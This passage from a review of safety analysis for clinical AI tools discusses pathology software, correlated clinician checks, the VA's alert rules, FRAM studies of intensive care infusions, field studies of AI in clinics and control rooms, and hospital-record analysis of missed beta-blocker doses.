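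The misplaced point also received a negligible rating because, in the hospital's experience so far, pathologists had still found the cancer. Jia and colleagues say they would have to revise the rating if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the slide. They cite an earlier experiment in which a pathologist changed a correct cancer reading to benign after the software flagged the slide correctly but pointed to the wrong place.

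That experiment provides only weak evidence. In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023), 16 pathologists read 610 slides without the software and then immediately again with it. The proportion of cancers they detected rose from 88.7% to 96.6%. In four of the 9,760 pairs of readings, a pathologist reversed a correct cancer reading even though the software had flagged the slide, and one of these involved a misplaced point. Raciti and colleagues, whose study Paige funded, thought all four were probably recording errors. Pathologists changed a correct benign reading to cancer 15 times, and the software was wrong in 12 of those cases. The simulation could not show whether pathologists' vigilance would decline over months of routine use.

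If vigilance did decline, the hospital's risk matrix would barely register it:

| Probability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Low | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

The software has a low probability of misplacing points, and a pathologist's loss of vigilance does not increase it. If the team raised the severity from negligible to moderate, which it defines as severe injury with expected recovery, the overall risk would still be minor. Even if the severity were death or permanent harm, the overall risk would only be moderate, which the team can accept if the benefits outweigh the risk. So for a rare software error, no decline in the pathologist's checking could produce a "major" risk rating, which would oblige the hospital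 to act.

All the causes listed for the eight hazards are model errors or technical failures, and none concerns what a pathologist does. The team could also have applied SHARD's guidewords to the pathologist's review, where "omission" could mean accepting a slide without examining it and "early" could mean clicking the AI button before forming an opinion. "Early" has a practical meaning because Paige designed the software to hide its output behind that button, which encourages independent judgement.

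The controls can also affect one another. One control against a missed cancer is immunohistochemistry, an extra tissue stain that a pathologist normally orders only when in doubt. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Diagnosis Improves the Efficiency of Pathologists in Prostatic Biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023) compared the work of four pathologists on 105 biopsies with and without Paige's software. According to Paige's summary of the study, the pathologists requested 39.2% fewer second opinions and fewer extra stains when they used the software. This may be a benefit, since much of that extra work is unnecessary. But when the software misses a cancer, the pathologist may be wrongly reassured and see no reason to order the stain or ask a colleague.

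### Checks that fail together

A hazard log that lists several controls can make a system look safer than it is. In an invented example, a doctor reviews each of AI Clinician's recommendations, a nurse questions the dose before changing the infusion, and a second doctor reviews the dose on the next round, before it has done harm. Each check catches 90% of wrong recommendations. If the checks fail independently, 1 in 1,000 wrong recommendations gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

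Now suppose that one shift in ten is so busy that each of the three checks catches only 45% of errors, compared with 95% on ordinary shifts. Each check still catches 90% on average. The table shows what happens to 10,000 wrong recommendations.

| | Ordinary shifts | Busy shifts | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the first doctor | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
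| Also missed by the nurse | 22.5 | 302.5 | 325 |
| Also missed by the second doctor | 1.1 | 166.4 | 167.5 |

About 1 in 60 errors now gets through, nearly 17 times the rate calculated by simple multiplication, and almost all of them on busy shifts. An auditor who measured each check separately over the year would find the expected 90% for each one. To discover the problem, the auditor would have to follow the same recommendations through all three checks, or separate the busy shifts from the rest.

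In the same example, a fourth check by the same hard-pressed staff would still let about 92 errors through. If the ward protected one of the three existing checks so that it caught 95% of errors even on busy shifts, only about 16 would get through. It could do this by giving that check to someone outside the ward, such as a pharmacist with a separate workload. The calculation is optimistic because it leaves out any influence the three people have on one another during a shift. If the nurse approves a dose because the doctor has already reviewed it, more errors will get through.

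### Building safety into the software

Developers can also try to make the software less likely to give dangerous advice, which would help on every shift. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this with AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Clinical experts helped define four hazardous decisions that involved too little or too much fluid or vasopressor. One was to give the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who had already accumulated more than 10 litres of fluid and had high central venous pressure.

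The team looked for these decisions at 984,269 points in past intensive care records. Clinicians had made 21,489 of them, and the original software would have recommended 20,079. The researchers then retrained the software with a penalty that discouraged hazardous advice but did not prohibit it. The retrained software would have recommended 18,929 of these decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

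The analysis also depended on what the records contained. A recorded balance above 10 litres can identify fluid overload only if staff have recorded the fluid. In the invented hazard log, the software recommends more fluid because the record is incomplete, and this safeguard would not detect that hazard. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may have been deliberate, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. The researchers suspected that time pressure explained others, but they had no data on it.

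Festor and colleagues used clinicians to define the hazards and as a standard of comparison. They did not study how a doctor would respond to a recommendation, and left bedside testing for later. Their results therefore concern the advice and do not show how well a doctor would catch the bad advice that remained.

### STPA at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Thomas and colleagues used STPA to study decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. Their analysis covered the organisation that maintains the software as well as care at the bedside. Most of this software follows human-written rules, such as one that triggers an alert about a dangerous drug interaction, and does not learn from data. They interviewed specialists and drew a control structure that included clinicians, the clinical councils that request new rules and the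 health IT team that writes them.

Three or four people managed the VA's roughly 4,000 rules. Reviewing each rule for an hour once a year would take 4,000 hours, more than two full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to write new rules or repair broken ones. The IT team usually learned that a rule was faulty only when a clinician chose to submit a ticket. Nobody was responsible for examining the available data on how the rules performed, and detailed logs were available for only 30 days. The team also received no structured feedback from investigations into patient harm, even when a rule had caused the harm.

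According to one available figure, clinicians overrode about 90% of alerts. This exaggerates how often they rejected advice, because the system counted overrides even for alerts that only gave information and had a single button, "OK". But the analysts also describe clinicians who had to accept impossible instructions in alerts before they could move to the next screen. This can lead clinicians to distrust useful alerts too.

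Staff also misunderstood each other's work. Many groups believed the IT team owned the rules and was responsible for keeping them clinically sound. In fact, the IT team built and repaired rules, and only a few specialties, such as pharmacy, had people who informally looked after their own. Conflicts between departments could therefore persist. For example, one rule automatically updated a patient's dosing weight after each new measurement. This helped on hospital wards, where staff often forgot to enter the weight, but disrupted chemotherapy plans, for which cancer specialists needed a fixed weight.

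The VA relied on clinicians to notice and report faulty advice, but a busy clinician may well notice a fault without reporting it. A learned model could make noticing and reporting harder, because its accuracy can decline gradually, without any single failure that someone would recognise and report.

The study provides limited evidence about short-staffed wards. Its control structure includes the administrators who allocate clinical staff, but the analysts placed them outside the study's focus and so found out much more about understaffing in the IT team than at the bedside. They also say that their lists of unsafe actions and scenarios are not exhaustive. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, co-wrote the report, which recommends more hazard analysis. Even so, the findings about staffing, logs and fault tickets are concrete enough for the VA to check.

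### When the remedy gives the clinician more to do

Analysts who find a problem with AI advice often make the person who reads the advice responsible for solving it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, noticed this in their own work on a tool that predicts complications of diabetes. Their analysis resembled SHARD and covered developers, suppliers and regulators as well as the doctor. The remedies they proposed for wrong or conflicting predictions included discussing the result with the patient, consulting the software's explanation and giving priority to clinical expertise. They recognised that these tasks could lengthen consultations and overload the doctor, who might also be blamed for problems that began with the training data.

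Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, centred an STPA on the clinician. They identified 12 unsafe control actions, including failing to verify the software's output properly, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. From these they derived six guidelines. Designers should make explanations clear, show how reliable the system is, let clinicians ask for more detail, encourage an appropriate level of trust, reveal conflicts between explanations, and keep mental workload low.

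One of the safety constraints behind the guidelines is "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system" (CADx is computer-aided diagnosis). Like "the clinician makes the final decision", this describes what a safe clinician would do, and the designer still has to make it achievable. Hagiwara and colleagues proposed an interface that warns clinicians when different methods of explaining the AI's answer disagree, on the theory that disagreement signals an unreliable explanation.

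They tried the measure on 40 images of skin lesions, without any clinicians. One version compared the areas of the image that two explanation methods highlighted. A score of 0.4 or less counted as low agreement, and the average was 0.13 with little variation, so most images would have triggered a warning. The lesion chosen to illustrate a useful warning scored 0.363, well above average. A second version, based on medical concepts, had an average agreement of 0.70. Unless designers set the threshold carefully, a safeguard against careless checking could give clinicians another alert to dismiss, and the fourth and sixth guidelines would conflict.

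The researchers grouped their scenarios into algorithmic limitations, system resource constraints, interface design and clinicians' trust, and prioritised the last two. They argue that SHARD considers interaction less explicitly than STPA does. That fairly describes how analysts have used the two methods, though safety researchers dispute whether STPA already covers the gap between imagined and actual work. In this case, the choice of priorities mattered as much as the method, because a clearer screen may save a doctor some time on each case but will not fix a staff shortage on a night shift.

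### How much experts foresee

Researchers can test expert predictions against what later happens. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports such a test of a method in which a team lists the ways each step of a process can fail and scores each one. Hospital teams had applied the method to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospital's reporting system. Seven of the nine they had missed were omitted doses, which a method with "omission" as a guideword might have prompted them to consider.

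The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The scores may still be right, because staff report only some incidents and may report certain kinds more readily than others. But the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about a "low" probability based only on a group's judgement, as the ratings in the Paige safety case largely are.

Different groups can also reach different results. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research found some of the methods used in health care had low reliability. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that experienced engineers will legitimately disagree about the same system, and that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete. He adds that engineers who start from an AI-drafted analysis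 may spend their time checking its entries and look less for what it left out. His argument is theoretical, but it suggests that safety teams could face the same problem as the clinicians they analyse.

Palm, Moen and Braut (2020) studied hazard identification meetings at two university hospitals in *Risk analyses in the intersection between patient and workplace safety*. They described the meetings as a process in which competent workers elaborated "their own risk picture". Participants felt able to speak freely, and managers followed up several of the problems they raised. Such a picture can be valuable but still represent work-as-imagined, even when it comes from people who do the job.

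Expert analysis is good at finding ways harm could occur. The Paige team found a risk created by the hospital's own privacy step, and the VA analysts found that nobody was monitoring the rules, without having to wait for a patient to be harmed. Experts can also identify which controls depend on the same person. But they cannot tell from a meeting how often pathologists look at the AI output first, or how much their checking gets worse on a busy day.

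Jia and colleagues recommend that hospitals record the software's output alongside the pathologist's final diagnosis, with the reason for any disagreement. This would show how often pathologists overrule the software. But when the two agree, the record would look the same whether the pathologist had examined the whole slide or just accepted the software's answer, so someone would also have to observe pathologists at work to tell the difference.

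## What observation and interviews on the ward add

Researchers observing clinicians usually shadow them for part of a shift, write down what happens and when, and ask about it once the work slows down. Interviews can cover events that no observer saw, such as a difficult night shift weeks earlier, but they yield only work-as-disclosed, or what people say they do. In a walk-through, a staff member takes the researcher through a task, for example from the prescription chart to the running pump, and explains each step where it happens.

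Field notes are hard to turn into entries in a hazard log. A week of shadowing may record hundreds of small events, most of which ended well, while the log has a line for each way a patient could come to harm. Analysts need an intermediate description that shows how the events affect one another.

### How FRAM turns field notes into a model

Hollnagel proposed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to address this problem. In 2004 he presented it as a way to explain accidents, and by 2012 he had widened it to everyday work, including work that goes well. The change fits his distinction between Safety-I, in which safety means that few things go wrong, and Safety-II, in which it means that many things go right.

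An analyst using FRAM begins by listing functions, which are things people or machines do, such as ordering a drug or programming a pump. Each function has six aspects. The table shows all six for a nurse starting an insulin infusion.

| Aspect | Meaning | Starting an insulin infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What sets the function off, or what it works on | The doctor's order |
| Output | What the function produces | Insulin running at a set rate |
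| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The patient has a working line into a vein |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A nurse, a pump and a syringe of insulin |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The written prescription and the pump's dose limits |
| Time | When the function must happen, or how long it may take | Soon after the blood sugar result |

The analyst then links the functions, because the output of one can be an aspect of another. Ordering the insulin produces a prescription, which guides the nurse who sets the pump and gives a second nurse something to check the settings against. Next, the analyst records how each output varies in practice, such as a prescription that may be late or vague. Finally, the analyst follows one situation through the model to see how the variations combine.

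Suppose a busy doctor gives an insulin order aloud and leaves for another patient. One nurse sets the pump from memory. A second nurse, who has to check it, cannot leave the next bed for 20 minutes and then has no prescription to check against, only the first nurse's account of what the doctor said. The unit could cope with a spoken order if the check were prompt and both nurses had heard the doctor, or with a late check if there were a written prescription. When the order is spoken and the check is late, nobody can tell whether the first nurse misheard the rate.

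Hollnagel uses the term "functional resonance" for variations in everyday work that combine and reinforce each other, as small vibrations can. Variations can also cancel out, as when a nurse who feels uneasy about a spoken order asks a colleague for a more thorough check. A Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) model can show that a dangerous combination is possible, but analysts need other evidence to estimate how likely it is.

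### The SAM project in an English intensive care unit

The SAM project prepared for AI-controlled infusion pumps, which the participating hospital did not yet have. According to its web page, the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the team focused more on the clinical system than on the technology. They studied an intensive care unit in a teaching hospital in the English Midlands. The unit generally had one nurse for each patient. Doctors wrote prescriptions on paper, and the pumps held a library of drugs with dose limits. A very sick patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once.

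*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes the unit's work as 38 functions. Ordering, giving and double-checking drugs varied most. Ideally, a nurse works from a specific and complete written prescription. In practice, a doctor might give an urgent order aloud and write it up afterwards, or order "fluids" without giving details. If an infusion was about to run out and no doctor was free to renew it, the nurse might continue it and obtain the prescription later. Whether a nurse queried a missing detail depended partly on how much the detail seemed to matter, and partly on whether the doctor was at the next bed or away from the ward.

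Nurses also had to decide which drug to give first, because a patient might have fewer usable lines than drugs due, and some drugs cannot share a line. They sometimes ran a drug faster than normal to free a line. They might also use a line whose entry site was in poor condition if delaying an urgent drug seemed worse.

A second nurse should have checked each infusion before it started, but sometimes the check came afterwards or not at all. The two nurses often checked together, so the second did not reach an independent view. Checks could range from a brief confirmation for an experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug to a thorough check for a trainee giving a high-risk one. Conflicting policies were part of the problem, since nurses were not to leave their own patient but had to do so to check a colleague's infusion. The unit had one nurse per patient, so full staffing alone would not make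 the checks happen as described.

Furniss and colleagues avoided labelling these variations as good or bad because they wanted to understand the reasons for them first. A quick double check, for instance, may free a nurse to respond to somebody else's alarm. Withholding judgement probably helped staff to speak openly, but a hazard analyst also needs a decision on which drugs may be infused without a prescription, and for how long.

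The study's tables have a column for what "was observed", but much of the evidence came from conversation. The project's own clinicians described their work in roughly monthly workshops between September 2018 and May 2019, and a nurse contributed most. The researchers added two walk-throughs, demonstrations of the equipment, and Furniss's experience of an earlier research project on infusions in English hospitals. The model therefore relies heavily on what a few people from one unit said. Their account is still credible, because they volunteered departures from the rules that a defensive team would have hidden.

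The project also included 26 interviews, which Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, report. The interviewees were 13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four patients and four regulators. They discussed a 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin, at three levels of automation:

| Level | What the pump does | What the nurse does |
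|---|---|---|
| Manual | Delivers insulin at the rate the nurse sets | Checks about 70 pieces of information, sets the pump, and adjusts the rate after each blood sugar result |
| Automated | Checks barcodes, programmes itself and sets its own limits, without final human confirmation | Steps in if the patient's records suggest that the standard protocol may not work |
| Autonomous | Also chooses the protocol, measures blood sugar continuously and changes the rate within set limits | Supervises |

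Several interviewees expected AI to free up clinicians' time. An intensive care nurse doubted it, because checking the pumps was part of assessing the patient, and a machine that adjusted them would "only free up seconds". Going to the pump was also a chance to look at the patient and talk to them. If the hazard log for an autonomous pump relies on the nurse to notice that the patient looks unwell, it relies on bedside visits that the pump makes less necessary.

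A staff member who worked in education worried that colleagues would glance at an autonomous pump and assume all was well. The same person asked what the pump would do if it had reached the usual maximum of four millilitres of insulin an hour and the patient's blood sugar still was not falling, and whether it might go to six, eight or twelve before alerting anyone. A designer can act on that question directly. The prediction about complacency is less certain because the staff were imagining a pump that was not yet on their unit.

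### What each method contributes

The SAM team analysed its scenarios with FRAM, with NHS Digital's SMART approach, which uses bow-tie diagrams, and with SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. Analysts using SHERPA break a task into steps and check each step against a list of ways it can fail, such as leaving out an action or doing the right thing to the wrong object. They then consider what makes each failure more likely, such as time pressure or a confusing screen. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post by Furniss for his employer, the consultancy Human Reliability, extends the list of steps to include those the AI carries out and the points where a person has to take over.

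The methods draw attention to different things. The table illustrates this with problems that each could reveal in the insulin case.

| Method | Manual pump | Automated pump | Autonomous pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | The nurse types the wrong rate. | The nurse scans the right barcode but loads the wrong syringe. | The nurse doesn't respond when the pump hands back control. |
| Bow-tie analysis | The second nurse's check is the main barrier between a wrong rate and dangerously low blood sugar. | A barcode match replaces that barrier. | The dose limits and the nurse's supervision are the remaining barriers. |
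| FRAM | The nurse fills the gaps in an incomplete prescription. | The pump cannot fill the gaps, so the insulin waits. | The nurse goes to the pump less often and sees less of the patient. |

SHERPA is good at finding slips, which Furniss and colleagues purposely left out of their FRAM analysis because they thought a list of errors would lead the team back to fixing faults one at a time. Their model would therefore not reveal that someone might pick up the wrong syringe. But a SHERPA analysis starts from a list of steps. If the list begins with "read the prescription", the analyst may consider a nurse who misreads it but overlook a prescription that doesn't exist yet. Bow-tie analysis is the only one of the three that sets out the route to harm and the barriers along it, which a hazard log needs. It shows that a barrier exists, but not that the second nurse has to leave another patient to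 provide it.

A hospital with time for only one method could get much of the benefit by walking through the task with a nurse before starting the analysis. Its list of steps or barriers would then at least describe work that staff actually do.

### From one observation to a changed hazard log

The incomplete prescriptions show how field evidence can change a hazard log. Suppose a manufacturer's log for an automated insulin pump lists a requirement that the pump start only with a complete electronic prescription. That looks like a strong control against a wrong dose.

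On the unit, however, prescriptions were sometimes incomplete or written after the drug was given. An analyst can trace the prescription through the FRAM model and find that the nurse needs it to set the pump, the second nurse needs it for the check, and both need it for the record. With a manual pump, the nurse can make up for a missing or incomplete prescription by asking the doctor or using experience, but the automated pump has no complete prescription to match the barcodes against.

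The analyst then considers a night when the only doctor is busy with an emergency. Either the pump will not start and the patient's blood sugar keeps rising, or the nurse gets round the block, perhaps by entering a made-up prescription, which leaves a false order in the record that other staff may trust. Furniss and colleagues warn that a system which refused every drug without a formal prescription "could be disastrous in urgent cases". The log needs a new entry because a control meant to prevent one hazard can cause another. Both versions below are invented.

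| Line | Manufacturer's entry | Entry after fieldwork |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient receives insulin at the wrong rate. | The patient receives insulin late or at the wrong rate. |
| Cause | Someone programmes the pump incorrectly. | The prescription is missing or incomplete when the patient needs insulin, and the nurse has to wait or work around the pump. |
| Risk control | The pump starts only with a complete electronic prescription. | The pump has a spoken-order mode with tighter dose limits and a short time limit. It alerts the doctor, and a named deputy if the doctor doesn't respond. |
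| Who provides the control | The manufacturer | The manufacturer provides the mode. The hospital names a deputy for every shift. |
| Likelihood after the control | Low | Medium, until the unit has counted incomplete prescriptions and measured how long doctors take to respond. |

The new entry has a higher likelihood even though the control is better. The fieldwork showed that prescriptions can be incomplete, but not how often, so the analyst has no basis for rating the likelihood "low".

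The SAM team considered a similar design, in which a nurse would record an unprescribed drug and the system would immediately ask a doctor to authorise it. According to Human Reliability, the nurses said that nobody could build this into the system. They felt uncomfortable telling managers about the practice because they expected managers to "double down and exclude it". On short-staffed shifts, the alert would also go to the doctor whose absence had caused the problem, which is why the invented entry names a deputy.

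The University of York's page recommends analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or clinical system. The insulin example supports this advice, because the pump works exactly as its manufacturer intended and the hazard arises from how the pump, the prescription and the doctor's workload combine. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, also criticise safety assurance that concentrates on the technology's overall performance. Analysing the whole pathway takes longer, and a manufacturer cannot complete it alone because every hospital's pathway differs.

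Observation and interviews can also reveal that necessary equipment is missing. An automated pump needs an electronic prescription, but the SAM unit used paper prescriptions. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) write in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to electronic records.

### AI tools in clinics and control rooms

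Google's eye-screening software in Thailand is an early and much-cited example of a tool that met unexpected conditions. The software checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In a 2020 paper, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on its use in 11 clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The software rejected more than a fifth of the pictures as not clear enough, and those patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

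*Towards Clinically Useful AI* (Zając, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the problem as a mismatch between the workflow the developers envisioned and the reality for local staff and patients. Rejecting a poor picture is a sensible safeguard against the software guessing, but a patient who is referred elsewhere and cannot afford a day's travel may not be screened at all. A nurse could prevent some of these referrals by retaking the picture, but might not have time when the waiting room is full. The screening study is now six years old and is a poor guide to the accuracy of current software, but a clinic that installs a better model may still have the same lighting and the same queue.

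Zając and colleagues also mention a US hospital where software advised on whether to admit emergency patients with suspected heart problems. The software relied on test results that reached the hospital's system only after the clinician had decided. In such a case, the clinician's review would not work as a risk control, however well trained or willing the clinician was.

People can settle questions of timing and responsibility before a tool comes into use. In *Before Deployment*, Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) followed preparations for Apollo, a commercial tool that analyses brain MRI images while the patient is still being scanned and flags possible urgent findings. The Danish hospital had a stroke unit but could not dissolve or remove clots itself. Between 2019 and 2024, Nielsen interviewed six people and spent about 60 hours observing, roughly 45 of them in neurology and radiology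 departments.

The participants had to agree on what the software could influence, how to get images and results through the hospital's systems in time, and where to display the results among the existing screens. They also negotiated who should notice a suggestion and respond to it. A radiographer operates the scanner, a radiologist interprets the images and a neurologist treats the patient, so a control in the hazard log such as "the clinician reviews the output" could refer to any of them.

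Throughout the early talks, people tied Apollo's legitimacy to keeping professional judgement with the clinicians. The hospital accepted the assumption safety analysts make before anyone could test it in routine use. The first author managed projects for Cerebriu, Apollo's developer. This gave her unusual access but also an interest in the outcome, and she describes the steps she took to allow for that interest. The study is best read as an account of how people construct work-as-imagined for a new tool.

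In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied a control room in Wales before anyone had built a tool. A clinician and an allocator there decide when to send a specialist critical care team to an emergency. Almost 2,000 emergency calls a day appear on their list, an average of one every 43 seconds, and about 15 lead to a specialist team being sent. Each has at least four screens, a tablet, a telephone and a radio. One researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work, then systematically recorded 22 hours across five shifts. Interactions occurred about once every two minutes.

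Wilson and colleagues identified three main decisions: whether to open a call on the list, whether to pursue it further, and whether to send a specialist team. They consider the first the most promising place for AI, because help there could be unobtrusive, but the software would still be difficult to design. If it highlighted one call in 20, it would flag about 100 a day, at least 85 of which would not need a specialist team. If it failed to highlight a serious call, staff might never open it, so their judgement at the later steps could not correct the mistake. Wilson and colleagues are also cautious because, in an earlier trial, accurate software for recognising cardiac arrest did not improve dispatchers' decisions.

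Neither the Danish nor the Welsh study can show how staff shortages affect routine use. Some of the clearest evidence on workload comes from ordinary prescribing alerts. *Using sociotechnical theory to understand medication safety work in primary care* (Jeffries, Salema and colleagues, 2023) is based on 23 interviews with 20 prescribers at nine English general practices. One GP met most alerts while signing the day's 60 repeat prescriptions, with no patient in the room, and would not act on a minor one. Another, who worked across several sites of the same practice, saw few alerts at a stable site that reviewed patients' medicines regularly and many more at a site with high staff turnover. The staff who knew their patients least may therefore have had the most warnings.

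A GP may also have good reason to dismiss an alert. One GP explained that some epilepsy drugs carry serious warnings, but that leaving the patient to have seizures would be more dangerous. A count of dismissed alerts would not distinguish this decision from a dismissal made in a hurry.

AI may also affect how many staff are available to check its output. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes the night shift of Susan, a fictional American nurse whose story combines the experiences of real nurses. She had asked not to work that night but found nobody who could override the AI scheduling system. A remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her visit to one patient to send her to another. Later she searches AI-written summaries and orders for errors. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Analysts who keep a separate hazard log for each product could count on Susan's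 full attention eight times, while the scheduling software determines how many colleagues she has.

The AI Now Institute, which published the report in November 2026, is an advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry. Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, industry and news sources, and comments from a workshop. A composite character cannot show how common such a shift is, and an advocacy group has reason to choose striking examples. Hospitals can check the underlying concern quite easily by listing every AI tool that prompts the same nurse for a response and adding up the time the responses take.

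### What an observer can miss

Rare events may not happen while anyone is watching. If a serious lapse occurs at random, on average once every 100 hours, a researcher who observes for 22 hours has about an 80% chance of seeing none. Observers can estimate the frequency of common events if they sample enough of them. Blandford, Furniss and colleagues (2020) did this for infusions in *Intravenous infusion practices across England and their impact on patient safety*. They found that errors and discrepancies were common but that most had little potential for harm. A hospital could count checks of AI output in the same way if it included nights, weekends and its worst-staffed shifts.

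Short-staffed shifts are hard to study. Jeffries and colleagues approached 41 general practices, and 32 declined or did not respond, often because they lacked time or staff. The study may therefore have missed the practices under the most strain. None of the field studies described here compared the same AI tool on fully staffed and short-staffed shifts.

Even a complete record of what staff did would not establish whether their actions harmed patients. An observer can see a nurse give an urgent drug on time through an intravenous line in poor condition. An infection might appear days later, but the patient might have died if the nurse had waited for a new line. To judge the decision, researchers would need to follow many patients and compare outcomes between those whose nurses used the existing line and those whose nurses waited for a new one.

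Staff may also check more carefully when an observer is present. Researchers can reduce this effect by staying long enough for people to get used to them, but they also have to respect privacy. In the Welsh control room, the terms of ethical approval kept the observer too far from the screens to read them, so the observer could record what staff said to each other but not which calls they passed over. What observers learn also depends on who they are. The SAM nurses told researchers about the unprescribed drugs but did not want their managers to know, so a safety officer who reports to those managers could spend a week on the same unit and hear nothing about the drugs.

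## What hospital records reveal and what they leave out

Electronic patient records cover every night and weekend, and staff produce them without a researcher in the room. A large hospital accumulates millions of time-stamped prescriptions, doses, blood pressure readings and diagnoses, far more than anyone could observe. But staff keep these records to treat patients and account for their care, and they often don't note why they skipped something.

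*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) most explicitly proposes using hospital records to correct a hazard analysis. It adds a third term, work-as-observed, for the partial picture of actual work that recorded data can give.

### From records back to the hazard analysis

The framework has four parts: the real world, work-as-imagined, work-as-observed and the safety case. Experts describe the clinical work and list its hazards, which gives work-as-imagined. Machine learning finds patterns in the records of the same work, which gives work-as-observed. The analysts compare the two, correct the hazard analysis where the records contradict it, and revise the safety case. The hospital may then change its practice or start recording something new, and the next round of data reflects the change.

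*Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) is a doctoral thesis that describes the work again seven months later. It calls safety analysis often "open loop", because little information returns from daily operation to confirm or correct it. The thesis presents the method as combining Safety-I and Safety-II. Experts list what could go wrong, and the records, which also cover care that went well, help show which suspected causes occur in practice.

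This scheme uses machine learning to analyse past care, not to advise clinicians. Its worked example, about a heart drug, involves no AI decision support.

### A drug that patients can no longer swallow

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Patients who took them before chest surgery should normally continue afterwards, because stopping raises the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The team chose oesophagectomy, the removal of the food pipe, as its example because this operation makes the simple rule hard to follow.

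After the operation, the patient cannot take tablets, especially in the first week. If the surgeon has fitted a feeding tube, some drugs can go through it. Otherwise the patient needs an injection or infusion, but bisoprolol, a common beta-blocker, has no injectable form. The doctor has to choose another drug, such as metoprolol, and work out an equivalent dose. The pharmacist then has to supply it and the nurse has to give it. Some patients also receive painkillers through an epidural, a fine tube placed near the spinal cord. This can lower blood pressure, and adding a beta-blocker can make the drop dangerous.

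The team drew a flowchart of these decisions and applied the SHARD guidewords to it. "Omission" meant that a patient who had been taking the drug did not get it, and "commission" that a patient got it unnecessarily. "Incorrect" covered the wrong beta-blocker, too small a dose and too large a dose. The team did not list "early" and "late" separately, because they expected the two dose hazards to capture any harm from bad timing.

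The flowchart showed professional roles but not how many nurses were on duty. The analysts added staffing and equipment failures to their table of causes separately. They then focused on omission, for which they had listed five causes.

| Possible cause of a missed beta-blocker | Did the team have data on it? |
|---|---|
| The patient has low blood pressure, perhaps because of an epidural, and the nurse withholds the drug. | Yes |
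| The doctor prescribes, or the pharmacist supplies, a form the patient cannot take. | No |
| Nobody prescribes or supplies the drug. | No |
| The ward is short of staff and nurses miss doses. | No |
| The pump or infusion device fails. | No |

### Six variables from 7,202 hospital stays

The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. The team looked beyond oesophagectomy to chest surgery in general so that it would have enough cases, and included other operations for comparison. It found 7,202 relevant hospital stays and extracted six variables for each.

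| Variable | How the team defined it |
|---|---|
| Surgery | Definitely, possibly or not through the chest, according to the procedure code |
| Beta-blocker before surgery | Any use in hospital before the operation |
| Beta-blocker after surgery | Use within 24 hours of the operation |
| Low blood pressure | Below 100 mmHg at the first reading after 6 a.m. the next day |
| Epidural | A catheter placed for an epidural |
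| Atrial fibrillation | A diagnosis code for the stay |

Under these definitions, work-as-observed can differ from work-as-done. A patient who took a beta-blocker at home and arrived on the morning of surgery would count as not having taken it. One whose blood pressure dropped at midnight and recovered by six would count as having normal blood pressure.

The team analysed the variables with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables that are statistically related. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In structure learning, software searches possible diagrams for one that scores well on the data. The software then estimates the probabilities in the tables. The arrows do not establish causes, but they can help separate direct links from indirect ones. If nurses withheld the drug only because of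 low blood pressure, then patients with the same blood pressure should be equally likely to receive it whether or not they had an epidural. The network would then need no direct link between the epidural and the drug.

For patients who had taken a beta-blocker before definite chest surgery, the network gave these estimates:

| Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation without the drug after surgery | 60% |
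| Atrial fibrillation with the drug after surgery | 49% |
| Patients given the drug when blood pressure was not low | 45% |
| Patients given the drug when blood pressure was low | 24% |

If the drug caused the whole difference in atrial fibrillation, giving it to nine patients would prevent one case. Both comparisons agreed with the experts' analysis, which had listed atrial fibrillation as the effect of a missed dose and low blood pressure as a cause of missed doses.

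### The suspected nurses' workaround

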